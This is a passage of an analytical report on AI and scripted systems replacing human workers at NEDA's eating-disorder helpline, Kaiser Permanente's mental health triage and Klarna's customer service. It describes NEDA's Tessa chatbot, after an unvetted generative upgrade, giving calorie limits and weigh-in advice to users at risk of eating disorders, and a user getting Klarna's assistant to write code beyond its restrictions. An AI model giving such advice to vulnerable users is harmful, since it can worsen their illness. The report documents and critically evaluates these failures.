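NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, about two months after the trial appeared. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University, who helped lead the team, had called it "the fastest research-to-practice translation I've ever seen." She told MDedge that NEDA would offer Tessa to people at high risk of an eating disorder and to people who screened positive for one. But the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA offered it only to people at risk. That restriction would have been hard to keep once NEDA planned to move helpline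 users to Tessa, because many people who contact such a helpline are already ill.

Cass, formerly X2AI, operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge. Later in 2022, it upgraded its chatbots with what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature." The feature used generative AI to compose new sentences instead of picking from stored ones.

The two organizations disagree about whether NEDA had accepted this change. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told NPR that it was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson replied that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA "did not and would not have approved" it. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports both statements, but neither it nor the Wall Street Journal quotes the contract. Both statements could be true, because a contract can let a vendor upgrade its software without requiring it to warn the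 client. In that case, NEDA had agreed in advance to changes it had no way to judge.

Rauws said that Cass limited the feature to authoritative sources, attached disclaimers to its answers, and, when users pointed out flaws, fixed them in less than an hour. These precautions are useful, but they differ from a pre-deployment evaluation. The randomized trial had measured the effect of a course of prewritten replies, so it provided no evidence about answers that software composes on the spot.

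In late May 2023, a NEDA spokesperson still cited the trial, telling Vice that Tessa followed "predetermined pathways" and had been tested on 700 women. If Thompson is right that NEDA didn't know about the upgrade, the spokesperson was sincere, and NEDA was about to rely much more heavily on a system it had misunderstood for months.

### The warnings and the weekend in May

The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating disorders charity in Massachusetts. Tessa had advised her to choose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one such as a bag of chips. She thought this clearly encouraged "diet culture." NEDA forwarded her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws says this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it. If both are right, somebody changed even the scripted part of the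 program after the researchers designed it.

According to Rauws, NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, from the generative feature. Thompson told Michigan Public that she did not know which incident he meant. Even if NEDA did report the answer, it could have mistaken it for another badly written script. But a second complaint within months would have been a good reason to ask Cass how Tessa produced its answers and to repeat the tests before giving the chatbot a larger role.

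In 2023, NEDA invited its helpline volunteers to stay on as "testers" of the chatbot only after it had announced the closure. One volunteer, Faith Fischetti, tried the chatbot by herself after the March email and got links unrelated to her questions.

NPR broadcast its story about the closure on May 24, which led many curious people to try the chatbot. One was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the eating disorders field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Tessa told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week and recommended a daily calorie limit, calorie tracking and daily weigh-ins. Doctors might give the same advice to a patient who needs to lose weight for health reasons, but it can worsen the illness in someone with anorexia.

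NEDA officials at first said in a social media post that Maxwell's account was a lie. Maxwell says they deleted the post after she sent them screenshots. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, also reports that Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, reproduced the fault. NEDA acted quickly, disabling Tessa less than 24 hours after it received the screenshots, but its response depended on outsiders who happened to be checking the chatbot.

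Thompson argued that the fault was rare and the conditions unusual. She told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600 percent and that "bad actors" were trying to trick the chatbot. Cass judged about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over the holiday weekend, or 0.1 percent, to be unhealthy. Questions about losing weight are among the first that an eating disorders chatbot should be able to handle, whoever asks them, even though people testing a chatbot after a news story behave differently from its usual users.

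The percentage also depends on counting messages instead of people. If an average conversation ran to 25 messages and each bad message fell in a different conversation, 1 conversation in 40 would have contained one. The lack of earlier complaints is also weak evidence that Tessa was safe. The Wall Street Journal reports that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots. And a user already inclined to diet may well be pleased with dieting tips. Reading the transcripts would have been a better check. At the research team's pace, reading all 25,000 messages from that weekend would have taken about ten hours.

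### How far this is a labor-cost case

NEDA had little to save in wages. At $5,000 a month per person, the figure from the earlier example, six associates would have cost it $30,000 a month, and unpaid volunteers did much of the remaining work. NEDA's managers gave other reasons for the closure. In an email on March 31, they wrote that NEDA now had a legal duty to report self-harm, suicidal thoughts and child abuse, which changed its training and daily work and was "driving up our insurance premiums." Lauren Smolar, a vice president, told NPR that the volunteers had no crisis training and that the waiting times were unacceptable. Thompson said the board had been reviewing the helpline for three years, which would mean the review began long before the union did.

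Some of these reasons still involve the cost of labor. A helpline that handles crises safely needs more trained people, and the associates had asked for more staff and training. By closing the service, NEDA avoided paying additional wages. But the insurance and legal duties would have been a burden even if volunteers had staffed the whole helpline, so it seems fairer to say that NEDA wanted to stop offering a risky service than that it wanted to offer it with fewer staff.

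The associates believed that NEDA was punishing them for organizing, and this was plausible because notice came only four days after certification. Their union filed a charge with the NLRB on April 3, alleging unlawful dismissal and a refusal to bargain. The NLRB's *NEDA* (2023), the docket for that charge, shows that on May 31 the agency approved the union's request to withdraw it. A separate docket, also titled *NEDA* (2023), shows that the agency approved the withdrawal of an individual's charge over discipline the same day. Neither docket contains a ruling or gives a reason for the withdrawal, and people withdraw charges for many reasons, including private settlements, so the allegation of retaliation remains unresolved.

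The timing is also evidence against wages as the main explanation. Cass added the generative feature in 2022, when Tessa was an extra on NEDA's website and nobody had announced that it would replace anyone. A wish to save on labor can hardly explain why NEDA failed to notice the change. A better explanation is that the service was free and NEDA did not check the vendor's work, which could also happen at an organization that was hiring.

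NEDA's actions in 2023 look more like what the labor-cost motive would produce. It set a closing date for the helpline before it looked for testers, and it gave Tessa a much larger role on two months' notice without finding out which version it had. NEDA may have been motivated by concern about liability or hostility to the union instead of wages, but the effect on the safety bar was similar, because each extra month of testing would have meant another month of running the helpline.

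NEDA also kept no fallback. It closed the helpline as planned although the chatbot was already offline. The union objected to a closure "without some kind of tested support in place" in a statement published in *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (Harper, 2023). Yet the decision to go ahead is also good evidence for NEDA's version of events, because an employer that needed a working substitute before it could dismiss its staff would have postponed the closure.

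Another charity took on much of the helpline's work. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders' *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023) announced that the Alliance had acquired NEDA's old number and redirected it to its own helpline, where licensed therapists answer on weekdays. The Alliance's calls had risen 75 percent in a year, and it had hired more therapists. NEDA now provides a screening tool and a search for treatment providers, and its *Get Help* page refers people who want to talk to someone to other organizations' helplines. The page does not list Tessa, which Thompson had said would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated its content.

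### When AI helps an overloaded line

NEDA's critics could not dismiss the helpline's waiting times, and a chatbot replies in seconds. But it might make things worse for the people who most need a human being.

*When AI Listens First* (2026) studies this with a queueing model, a mathematical description of how people arrive, wait and give up. Every caller in the model first talks to a generative AI system, which tries to judge how much danger the caller is in and offers emotional support. The system can then pass the caller to a human counselor. Some callers hang up while they wait.

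In this model, more accurate triage or more supportive conversation does not always improve a helpline's results once congestion and abandoned calls are taken into account. The model also suggests that, under fairly mild conditions, designers should put all their effort into either triage or emotional support. The choice depends on how effective each is and how much they reinforce each other.

A simple example with invented numbers, much cruder than the paper's model, shows how the number of counselors matters. Suppose 100 people call every hour and 20 of them are in serious danger. When counselors can't take everyone, callers get through at random and the rest hang up. A selective AI system passes on to the counselors 80 percent of the callers in danger and 10 percent of the others. A more sensitive one passes on 95 percent of those in danger, but also 40 percent of the others.

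| First contact | Callers in danger who reach a counselor, if counselors can take 30 calls an hour | The same, if they can take 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 18 |
| Selective AI | 16 | 16 |
| More sensitive AI | 11 | 19 |

On the overloaded line, either system is a large improvement. The sensitive one does worse than the selective one because it sends 51 people to counselors who have time for 30. On the well-staffed line, the selective system does harm because it screens out people whom a counselor would have reached. A manager who installed it there might see counselors getting only 24 calls an hour and lay off most of the counselors. Switching the AI off would then no longer restore the line's old performance.

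The example also assumes that callers are willing to talk to a machine. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automation. If half of the callers in danger hung up when they reached the AI, the well-staffed line would reach at most 10 of them instead of 18. The overloaded line could still do slightly better with the AI than without it.

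NEDA's plan fit neither column of the table because it left no NEDA counselors to whom Tessa could refer people. Since then, researchers have mostly studied chatbots as an addition to human care. *From Waitlists to Well-Being* (Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, 2026) models supervised AI support for patients waiting for therapy. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a randomized trial of a 30-minute session for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. The session's developers chose a rule-based chatbot, as Tessa's makers had.

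The case for AI varies widely even within the largest US crisis service, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that monthly calls rose by 87 percent between July 2022 and September 2025. Even so, the share that counselors answered rose from about 83 to about 90 percent, and the average wait stayed below 40 seconds. 988's phone service therefore looks more like the well-staffed line in the example, where a careless AI system could easily do harm.

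The answer rate for calls varied by state and was as low as 57 percent in one state in September 2025. Texts increased by 260 percent over the same period, and in the worst month people who texted waited more than 12 minutes on average. When a local center doesn't answer a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the 988 network generally passes it to counselors at a national backup center. NEDA had no such human backup for its chatbot.

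Keeping those people is difficult. AJMC's *Can the 988 Crisis Lifeline Keep Up With Demand* (2026) reports a survey that 159 of 206 centers completed. Only 29 percent were fully staffed, 87 percent had difficulty staffing for the number of contacts they received, and 89 percent had trouble finding the money to hire. An understaffed center that used AI would mostly be using it to cover a shortage.

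Answering more calls may also help less than expected. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) found that the 988 rollout raised answer rates most in states with the largest gaps in capacity, but it detected no fall in suicide deaths there and could rule out even modest short-run reductions. AJMC cites other research that links the launch to an 11 percent drop in suicide deaths among young people. Because the evidence for human counselors is this unsettled, a chatbot's ability to answer every message at once is weak evidence that it helps anyone.

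Neville reports that human counselors still handle every conversation at Crisis Text Line, which uses AI for triage and training, and that Trans Lifeline rejects AI altogether. But some Crisis Text Line volunteers have started using ChatGPT on their own to look up advice for the people they are texting with, and one told Neville about pasting in excerpts from real conversations to get suggestions. Because the volunteers are unpaid, this saves no wages, yet the people they text with are getting advice partly from a system that Crisis Text Line has not vetted for the purpose.

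## Mental health triage at Kaiser Permanente

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and what kind. At Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and hospital system, licensed therapists used to make that decision for people who called about their mental health. In January 2024, Kaiser's Northern California region assigned the first call to clerical staff who read questions from a script. By 2026 the dispute over this change had become largely about AI, although the telephone system relies mainly on people and a script.

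Most of the detailed evidence comes from the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which represents about 2,400 Kaiser psychologists, therapists and social workers in the region. The union has been negotiating a new contract since summer 2025, and its members' jobs are at stake. But its complaints include Kaiser's own scripts and screens, which are harder to dismiss than the union's opinions.

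### From a clinician's call to a script

NUHW (2025) describes the old triage system in a complaint to California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans. A clinician spent 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with each new patient, taking a short history, asking about self-harm and harm to others, making a preliminary diagnosis and choosing the next step. Patients in crisis went to the emergency room, those at risk got an appointment within 48 hours, and others got one within ten business days. Therapists new to triage spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague and generally needed a year to become fully competent.

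The call now goes to a telephone service representative, who needs only a high school diploma. The representative asks one to four questions, depending on the answers, and the call usually lasts less than three minutes. The first question in the adult script is whether the caller has had thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else "currently or in the last 5 days." If the caller says yes, the representative immediately transfers the call to a licensed clinician at a regional triage center.

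Otherwise the representative books a first appointment or refers the caller elsewhere, for example to an outside therapy company that takes mild to moderate cases. Since April 2025, representatives have also booked the 48-hour appointments. A caller who doesn't report thoughts of harm may therefore wait two weeks to speak to a licensed clinician. Therapists told the union that no clinician reviews the representatives' decisions.

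Patients can also skip the phone call and use the E-Visit, an online questionnaire for anxiety and depression that Kaiser introduced in late 2023. It uses eight of the nine questions from the PHQ-9, a standard test for depression, and all seven from the GAD-7, a similar test for anxiety. A further complaint, NUHW (2026), documents four runs of the E-Visit between April and June 2026, with answers at four levels of severity.

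| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What the E-Visit offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first page only) | 1 (first page only) | Stress support, self-care apps and classes, or a call to the local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

In the last run, the user gave the worst possible answer to all fifteen questions and saw no indication of how soon an appointment would be available. Kaiser left out the PHQ-9 question about self-harm and thoughts of being better off dead. Instead, it uses the first page to tell people with thoughts of harming themselves to call their clinic, and people with an emergency to call 911. Anyone who skims past that page misses those instructions and is never asked about self-harm. Four runs can show how a fixed scoring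 rule behaves, but not how many real patients it misdirects.

### The union's seventy cases

The 2025 complaint cites more than 70 therapist-reported cases since January of that year in which therapists believed the telephone system had led to worse care. At least one therapist reported a case on an "objection to assignment," a form union members use to notify managers of unsafe conditions.

In some cases, the representatives had missed high-risk patients. Many of the others involved delays. Callers with an addiction, for instance, waited up to ten business days for a therapist who could only refer them to the addiction department. Representatives also sent people with severe symptoms to outside companies, which sent them back to Kaiser. Other patients assumed the representatives were therapists and described traumatic experiences to them at length.

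In the most serious case the union describes in detail, a woman phoned Kaiser after a recent suicide attempt by overdose. The attempt was more than five days old, and she answered no when asked about thoughts of self-harm. The representative booked an ordinary appointment. When she arrived more than a week later, the therapist placed her on an involuntary psychiatric hold within minutes, and an ambulance took her to the hospital.

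Therapists say no evidence supports a five-day window for this kind of screening. The window is a fault in the script, and a licensed clinician who had to read the script word for word might also have missed her. The old system protected patients partly because clinicians were free to ask other questions.

The 70 cases don't provide an error rate. According to the union, Kaiser triages thousands of people a week this way. At only 2,000 a week, there would have been 56,000 calls in the 28 weeks before the complaint, and 70 cases would be 1 in 800. But therapists can report only the errors they notice, and the union calls the cases a "snapshot." The union also doesn't say how many mistakes licensed clinicians made under the old system. Kaiser could get a better figure from its own records by counting the patients given routine appointments who turned out to need urgent care, both before and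 after January 2024.

In a February 2025 survey that NUHW quotes, the state regulator had already concluded that Kaiser failed to show enough oversight to ensure mental health patients received suicide risk screening, assessment and treatment that met professional standards.

### Kaiser's account

Kaiser calls the claim that it intends to replace therapists with AI "categorically untrue." In a message to staff two days before a strike in March, Kaiser Permanente (2026) wrote that AI doesn't replace human assessment or make care decisions. Kaiser said it had increased the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25 percent in five years and had never laid any off there. It also cited training programs that enroll more than 400 people a year, and argued that AI could give clinicians more time for patients.

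Kaiser has also defended the two triage systems. In KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, Kaiser said it trains clerical staff to pass emergencies to clinicians. It described the E-Visit as "an additional path to getting care" and said every screen has a phone number. In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), a spokesperson said the tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity.

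Kaiser had written in a blog post that a health care professional reviews e-visit answers and that patients get a reply within four hours, but in the union's runs, documented in screenshots, referrals appeared within seconds. The post covers e-visits for about 30 health concerns and may not describe this one accurately. It is also possible that a professional reads the answers later, after the software has already steered the patient toward an app or a therapist.

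The hiring figures are good evidence against a plan to shrink the whole workforce, but they don't show what happened to triage. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, a clinician at Kaiser in Walnut Creek said her triage team had gone from nine people to three. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland, said Kaiser had moved her from triage to other duties in May 2025. Kaiser could easily have been using fewer licensed staff on the phones while hiring more therapists for treatment.

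Kaiser's reason for moving therapists off the phones is disputed. In October 2023, about three months before the new telephone system started, Kaiser settled with the state over long delays in mental health care. It agreed to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million, and acknowledged that it had too few providers. Moving therapists from the phones to treatment would be a sensible response to a shortage. The union believes the motive was to save money. In an earlier complaint about similar changes in Southern California, quoted by Courthouse News, it alleged that Kaiser had made them "in order to cut costs."

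Neither explanation involves much labor. At 10 to 15 minutes each, 2,000 calls a week would occupy about 8 to 13 full-time clinicians. Even 5,000 calls would occupy 21 to 31, or about 1 percent of the union's 2,400 members, though time for notes would add to this. Kaiser could therefore have kept clinicians on the phones for a few more months while it compared the script with their judgment, without losing much money or treatment time. In its replies to the union and the press, Kaiser has cited its training and hiring but no such comparison.

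### Cheaper staff or AI

Hiring a cheaper worker to read a script is a different kind of substitution from having software do the job. Unlike the E-Visit, a telephone representative can hear that a caller is crying and can book an urgent appointment for someone who reports feeling worse. The union often treats the telephone staff and AI as a single problem. In its announcement of the March strike, NUHW wrote that "Kaiser telephone operators and artificial intelligence decide the next step."

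The distinction isn't entirely clear. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that the union quotes Kaiser materials describing an intake system with "built-in logic and algorithm" that identifies a patient's level of distress before directing call-center staff to schedule care. If the software chooses the appointment and the representative only reads out the questions, the representative mostly operates the software. But such a system could still be a simple list of rules that most people wouldn't call AI.

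In California, unlicensed staff may ask callers questions on behalf of licensed staff, but they may not use the answers to assess a caller or decide when the caller needs to see a professional. This rule applies whether or not a computer is involved.

Another rule, on how health plans review requests for care, prohibits AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only licensed professionals may make that decision. Since the rule includes ordinary algorithms, it matters little whether the E-Visit counts as AI. It is harder to say whether offering someone an app instead of therapy is legally a decision about medical necessity. Kaiser denies that the E-Visit makes such decisions, but the union argues that it does, because members can't get covered therapy without a referral.

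If managers and regulators watch AI more closely than staffing, Kaiser's script may have avoided scrutiny that a chatbot would have received. Some evidence supports this. The union complained about the telephone staff in April and July 2025, and in July 2026 it still described the practices as "unaddressed." Its E-Visit complaint that month came amid a city hearing on Kaiser's use of AI. The state regulator told CalMatters that it was investigating, and that no union had previously complained about a health plan's use of algorithms or AI in mental health care. However, the contract dispute would probably have drawn attention to Kaiser anyway.

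Regulators have also acted against Kaiser's questionnaires without mentioning AI. In February 2026, Kaiser agreed with the US Department of Labor to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. Romeo quotes the announcement's accusation that Kaiser used patients' answers to questionnaires "to improperly prevent patients from receiving care." Kaiser said the matter did not involve AI.

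The more important difference may be in how the organization vets each change. Kaiser says it is evaluating an AI product before using it, as one would hope. But a new script and a cheaper team can look like an ordinary reorganization, and few managers would think to test it clinically, even though the patient faces the same risk of a missed emergency.

### The tool Kaiser was evaluating

The product comes from Limbic, a British company that sells AI assistants for intake and patient support. Kaiser told NPR in spring 2026 that it was considering Limbic to help members get care, but that it was "not in use at this time." Limbic's founder, Ross Harper, said that services across 63 percent of Britain's National Health Service had deployed its products and that the company was serving patients in 13 US states. Neither figure measures how often Limbic misjudges a patient. John Torous, a psychiatrist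 who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told NPR that clinical AI tools in general are "not well tested."

Rogers Behavioral Health, a treatment provider with sites in ten states, announced a partnership with Limbic in late 2024. In an August 2025 case study of the project, Limbic promoted "real-time routing and prioritization" of patients. Erin Quinlan, a behavioral specialist at Rogers, told Romeo about a patient at severe risk of suicide who needed inpatient care but entered the least intensive program in her building. She also estimated that at least one person in a typical group of eight or more did not belong there. Rogers replied that only its licensed clinicians decide on admission and placement.

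Quinlan and a former colleague said that misplacements increased after Limbic arrived, but neither gave an earlier count for comparison. Their account also comes from one side of a labor dispute. Rogers staff voted 54 to 4 to join NUHW in April 2026, and the union helps fund Capital & Main, the publication that ran the article. If Rogers is right that clinicians make every placement, some of the errors may be failures of human oversight rather than of the software alone.

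Kaiser would learn very little about such a tool from a single accuracy score. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 callers need urgent care. Software that rated every caller as routine would be right 96 percent of the time and would miss all 40. A useful evaluation would count how many urgent callers Limbic misses, and how many a clinician and a representative with the script each miss among similar callers.

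### The strike and the contract

Clinicians authorized a one-day strike with 92 percent of the vote in February 2026, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley Authorize* (2026). About 2,400 clinicians walked out on March 18, and more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them. The formal reason for the strike was that Kaiser had changed triage without bargaining over it. The strikers' wider fear was about future uses of AI, since Kaiser was not using AI for therapy, according to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026).

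The union wants its Northern California contract to state that the intention of new technologies, including AI, "is not to replace but to assist" therapists. Kaiser accepted that wording in its 2025 contract with mental health staff in Southern California but, by the union's account, refused it in the north because it wanted "flexibility." A company can want flexibility without planning to replace people, but the refusal weakens Kaiser's public assurances. The wording would probably not have stopped the January 2024 change, because a clerk with a script is not a new technology.

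Kaiser offered a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives instead. In a message to staff in June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said the committee would give input and recommendations on AI in mental health care, and complained that the union had rejected the idea outright. Kaiser had already agreed on a similar arrangement with another group of its unions, and *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) examines that arrangement in detail. The committee could have questioned a tool like Limbic before launch, but Kaiser would have been free to ignore its advice.

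The San Francisco Board of Supervisors held its hearing on July 21, and Kaiser declined to attend. Public employers in the city had paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the year before, so the supervisors represented a large customer as well as residents. Four days of mediation in August brought no agreement, and as of September 1 the two sides had scheduled no further sessions, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands*.

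That day the supervisors adopted a resolution opposing three of Kaiser's contract demands. According to KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026), Kaiser wanted the power to outsource care, exclude therapists from clinical decision-making and refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. Kaiser told the station that it "does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians."

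## Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

A wrong answer about a payment date is much easier to correct than a missed suicide risk, so a company that automates customer service can reasonably launch with less evidence than a health insurer would need. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in installments, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both replaced some customer service work with AI and later admitted to a mistake. Klarna's chief executive said the company had given too much weight to cost. Commonwealth Bank withdrew 45 redundancies after its staff pointed out that calls were increasing.

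### Klarna's first month with the assistant

Klarna's assistant runs on OpenAI's models and answers questions about payments, refunds and returns in a chat window. OpenAI's *Klarna* repeats results that Klarna published in February 2024, a month after the assistant went live. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their chats in less than 2 minutes, down from 11, and were about as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

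Outside suppliers employed the human agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said Klarna had needed 3,000 of them on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the suppliers and what it now expected to pay them, so each extra month of testing would have cost Klarna about $3.3 million. Few companies publish their savings on labor as directly as Klarna did.

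The assistant took two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents. Some of the agents may have been answering phones or email, which would explain part of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests that the assistant mostly took short, easy chats.

An outside test supports this. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, bought something through Klarna and questioned the assistant about it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024) describes a well-built tool that found the relevant passage in Klarna's documentation, added details of his order and passed anything more complicated to a person. Orosz tried for 15 minutes to make it invent an answer and failed. Another user got it to write computer code, so its restrictions had gaps, but a chatbot that mostly repeats approved text has fewer ways to mislead a customer than one that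 writes its own answers.

### How Klarna decided that the assistant was ready

Siemiatkowski first tried ChatGPT in November 2022, about 14 months before the launch. He describes the steps in between in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, which had invested in both Klarna and OpenAI. One team started with disputes, such as when a shopper says a package never came and the shop says it sent it. Within two months, the team was demonstrating a tool that helped employees gather evidence and decide cases. About two months later, the team had cleared a backlog that had always existed, and Klarna let the team try answering customers directly.

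Klarna had a rule that customers should always know whether they were talking to AI. During early tests, a bug meant that customers in a few thousand conversations weren't told. Klarna's staff read the transcripts and thought the assistant had done very well. Siemiatkowski says this convinced the company that the most important condition for launch was that customers be at least as satisfied with the assistant as with a human agent. As the assistant approached that level, Klarna became less nervous about releasing it.

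So Klarna did have a safety bar, and it concerned quality. Klarna also sensibly had employees use the technology before customers had to rely on it. The bug made for a fairer test than Klarna could properly have planned, because customers who know they are talking to a chatbot may rate it lower for that reason alone. But the customers in those conversations had not agreed to take part in a test.

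Customer satisfaction is a weak test of accuracy. A customer who is told that a payment is due on Friday, when it is due on Wednesday, will probably be pleased with the quick reply until a late fee arrives. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's key measure was whether the assistant made fewer and less severe mistakes than people, and that the company watched this closely. If so, Klarna was tracking the right measure, but its first-month results did not include an error rate, so readers could not compare it with the savings.

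The satisfaction scores also come from different groups of customers. When Siemiatkowski spoke to Sequoia Capital, about 30 percent of customers were not using the assistant, most often because they typed "Agent" as soon as the chat opened. The assistant's ratings therefore mostly excluded people who dislike chatbots. Human agents served those customers and also handled the harder questions.

Suppose, with invented scores out of 5, that human agents average 4.6 on easy questions and 4.2 on hard ones. The assistant then takes over the easy questions and averages 4.2, while the agents keep the hard ones. The company can truthfully report that customers rate the assistant and the agents equally, although customers with easy questions are less satisfied on average than before. In reality, these customers may well prefer the assistant. In March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in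 Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski says that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled person. Klarna could find out by randomly sending similar inquiries to the assistant or an agent and comparing the answers.

Even the drop in repeat inquiries has more than one possible cause. To prepare the assistant, Klarna had to improve instructions that Siemiatkowski admits were poor, and its human agents got the better instructions too. Some of the drop might have come from this rewriting. Some customers might also have given up instead of asking again.

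### Volume and cost as evidence

The figure that attracted the most attention, 700 agents, measures volume. A company presumably calculates such a figure by multiplying the number of chats its system handles by the time a person would have spent on each, then dividing by an agent's working hours, so a wrong answer that ends the chat counts as much as a right one.

By May 2025, Klarna's estimate of how many people's work the assistant did had risen, although the assistant's volume had apparently fallen. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people. If an agent works 160 hours a month, the 2024 figures imply about 3 minutes of agent time per conversation, and the 2025 figures about 6 minutes per errand. The assistant was handling harder questions by then, such as why Klarna had turned someone down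 for a service, and one errand might involve several conversations. But an outsider can't tell how much of the change reflects better performance and how much reflects a different way of counting.

Klarna also gave Kantrowitz the same results for speed, repeat inquiries and share of chats that it had given after the first month. Perhaps nothing had changed in 15 months, but new measurements would normally differ a little.

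Customer service managers often track "containment," the share of inquiries that end without reaching staff, and "deflection," the share they steer away from staff. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, warns that service suffers when improving such numbers becomes the strategy. If 1,000 people contact a company and 700 deal only with its chatbot, the company still doesn't know whether all 700 got the right answer or 100 of them gave up. It saves nearly the same labor either way, at least until those 100 contact it again or take their business elsewhere.

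Falling costs don't show that a system works either, and at Klarna they are only partial evidence of how much the system saved. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, found in Klarna's share prospectus that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by $37 million in the year after. Other uses of AI may have contributed to the first drop, since Klarna started working with OpenAI in 2023.

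Klarna also had plenty of room for ordinary improvements. March quotes Siemiatkowski as conceding that his company had not been the best at automated phone menus and lists of frequently asked questions. Orosz thought Klarna could have automated its basic support years earlier without a language model. A company that has already made those improvements would probably save less by copying Klarna, and would have less reason to accept the same risk of errors.

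### Klarna's change of course

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality." He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports both remarks and quotes a Klarna spokesperson saying "we're very much still AI-first." The new recruits were two freelance agents in a pilot that let them choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden.

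EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* called this a sharp reversal. A week later Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that such headlines were wrong and that Klarna was giving the assistant more work.

It is unclear whether Siemiatkowski was criticizing the assistant. Klarna planned to replace the few thousand agents it was using through suppliers, and he complained that outsourced agents had traditionally known little about the product and followed rigid templates. He may have meant that Klarna had spent too little on human support. That failure would still have come from the wish to save on labor, but it would have started long before the assistant was introduced. If he did mean the assistant, Klarna's satisfaction scores did not reflect the problem, because the company reported that month that they had held steady.

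The promise of a human agent dated back to at least 2024, when Siemiatkowski told CBS News that customers should still have that option and told Sequoia Capital that human agents would not disappear any time soon.

Klarna's later figures also look more like an adjustment. According to CXM (2025), Siemiatkowski told investors in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) contrasts this with Forrester analyst Kate Leggett's criticism that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI.

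The cost per transaction fell quickly at first. CX Dive (2025) reports a drop from 32 cents in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025, a period that began well before the assistant launched. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported $58 million in customer service and operations costs and 3.8 million transactions a day, which works out to about 17 cents each. This is a rough estimate, since the daily figure may cover a slightly different period. The total bill has started growing again:

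| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Same quarter a year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million | $57 million | −11% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | $44 million | +20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | +14% |

The rise in the third quarter of 2025 (Klarna, 2025) was slightly smaller than the 23 percent growth in customers' purchases. In the second quarter of 2026, purchases grew by 18 percent. So the assistant may have produced most of its savings early, with costs since then growing almost as fast as the business. Better-paid human agents could be part of the reason, but Klarna doesn't separate their pay from the other costs in that line.

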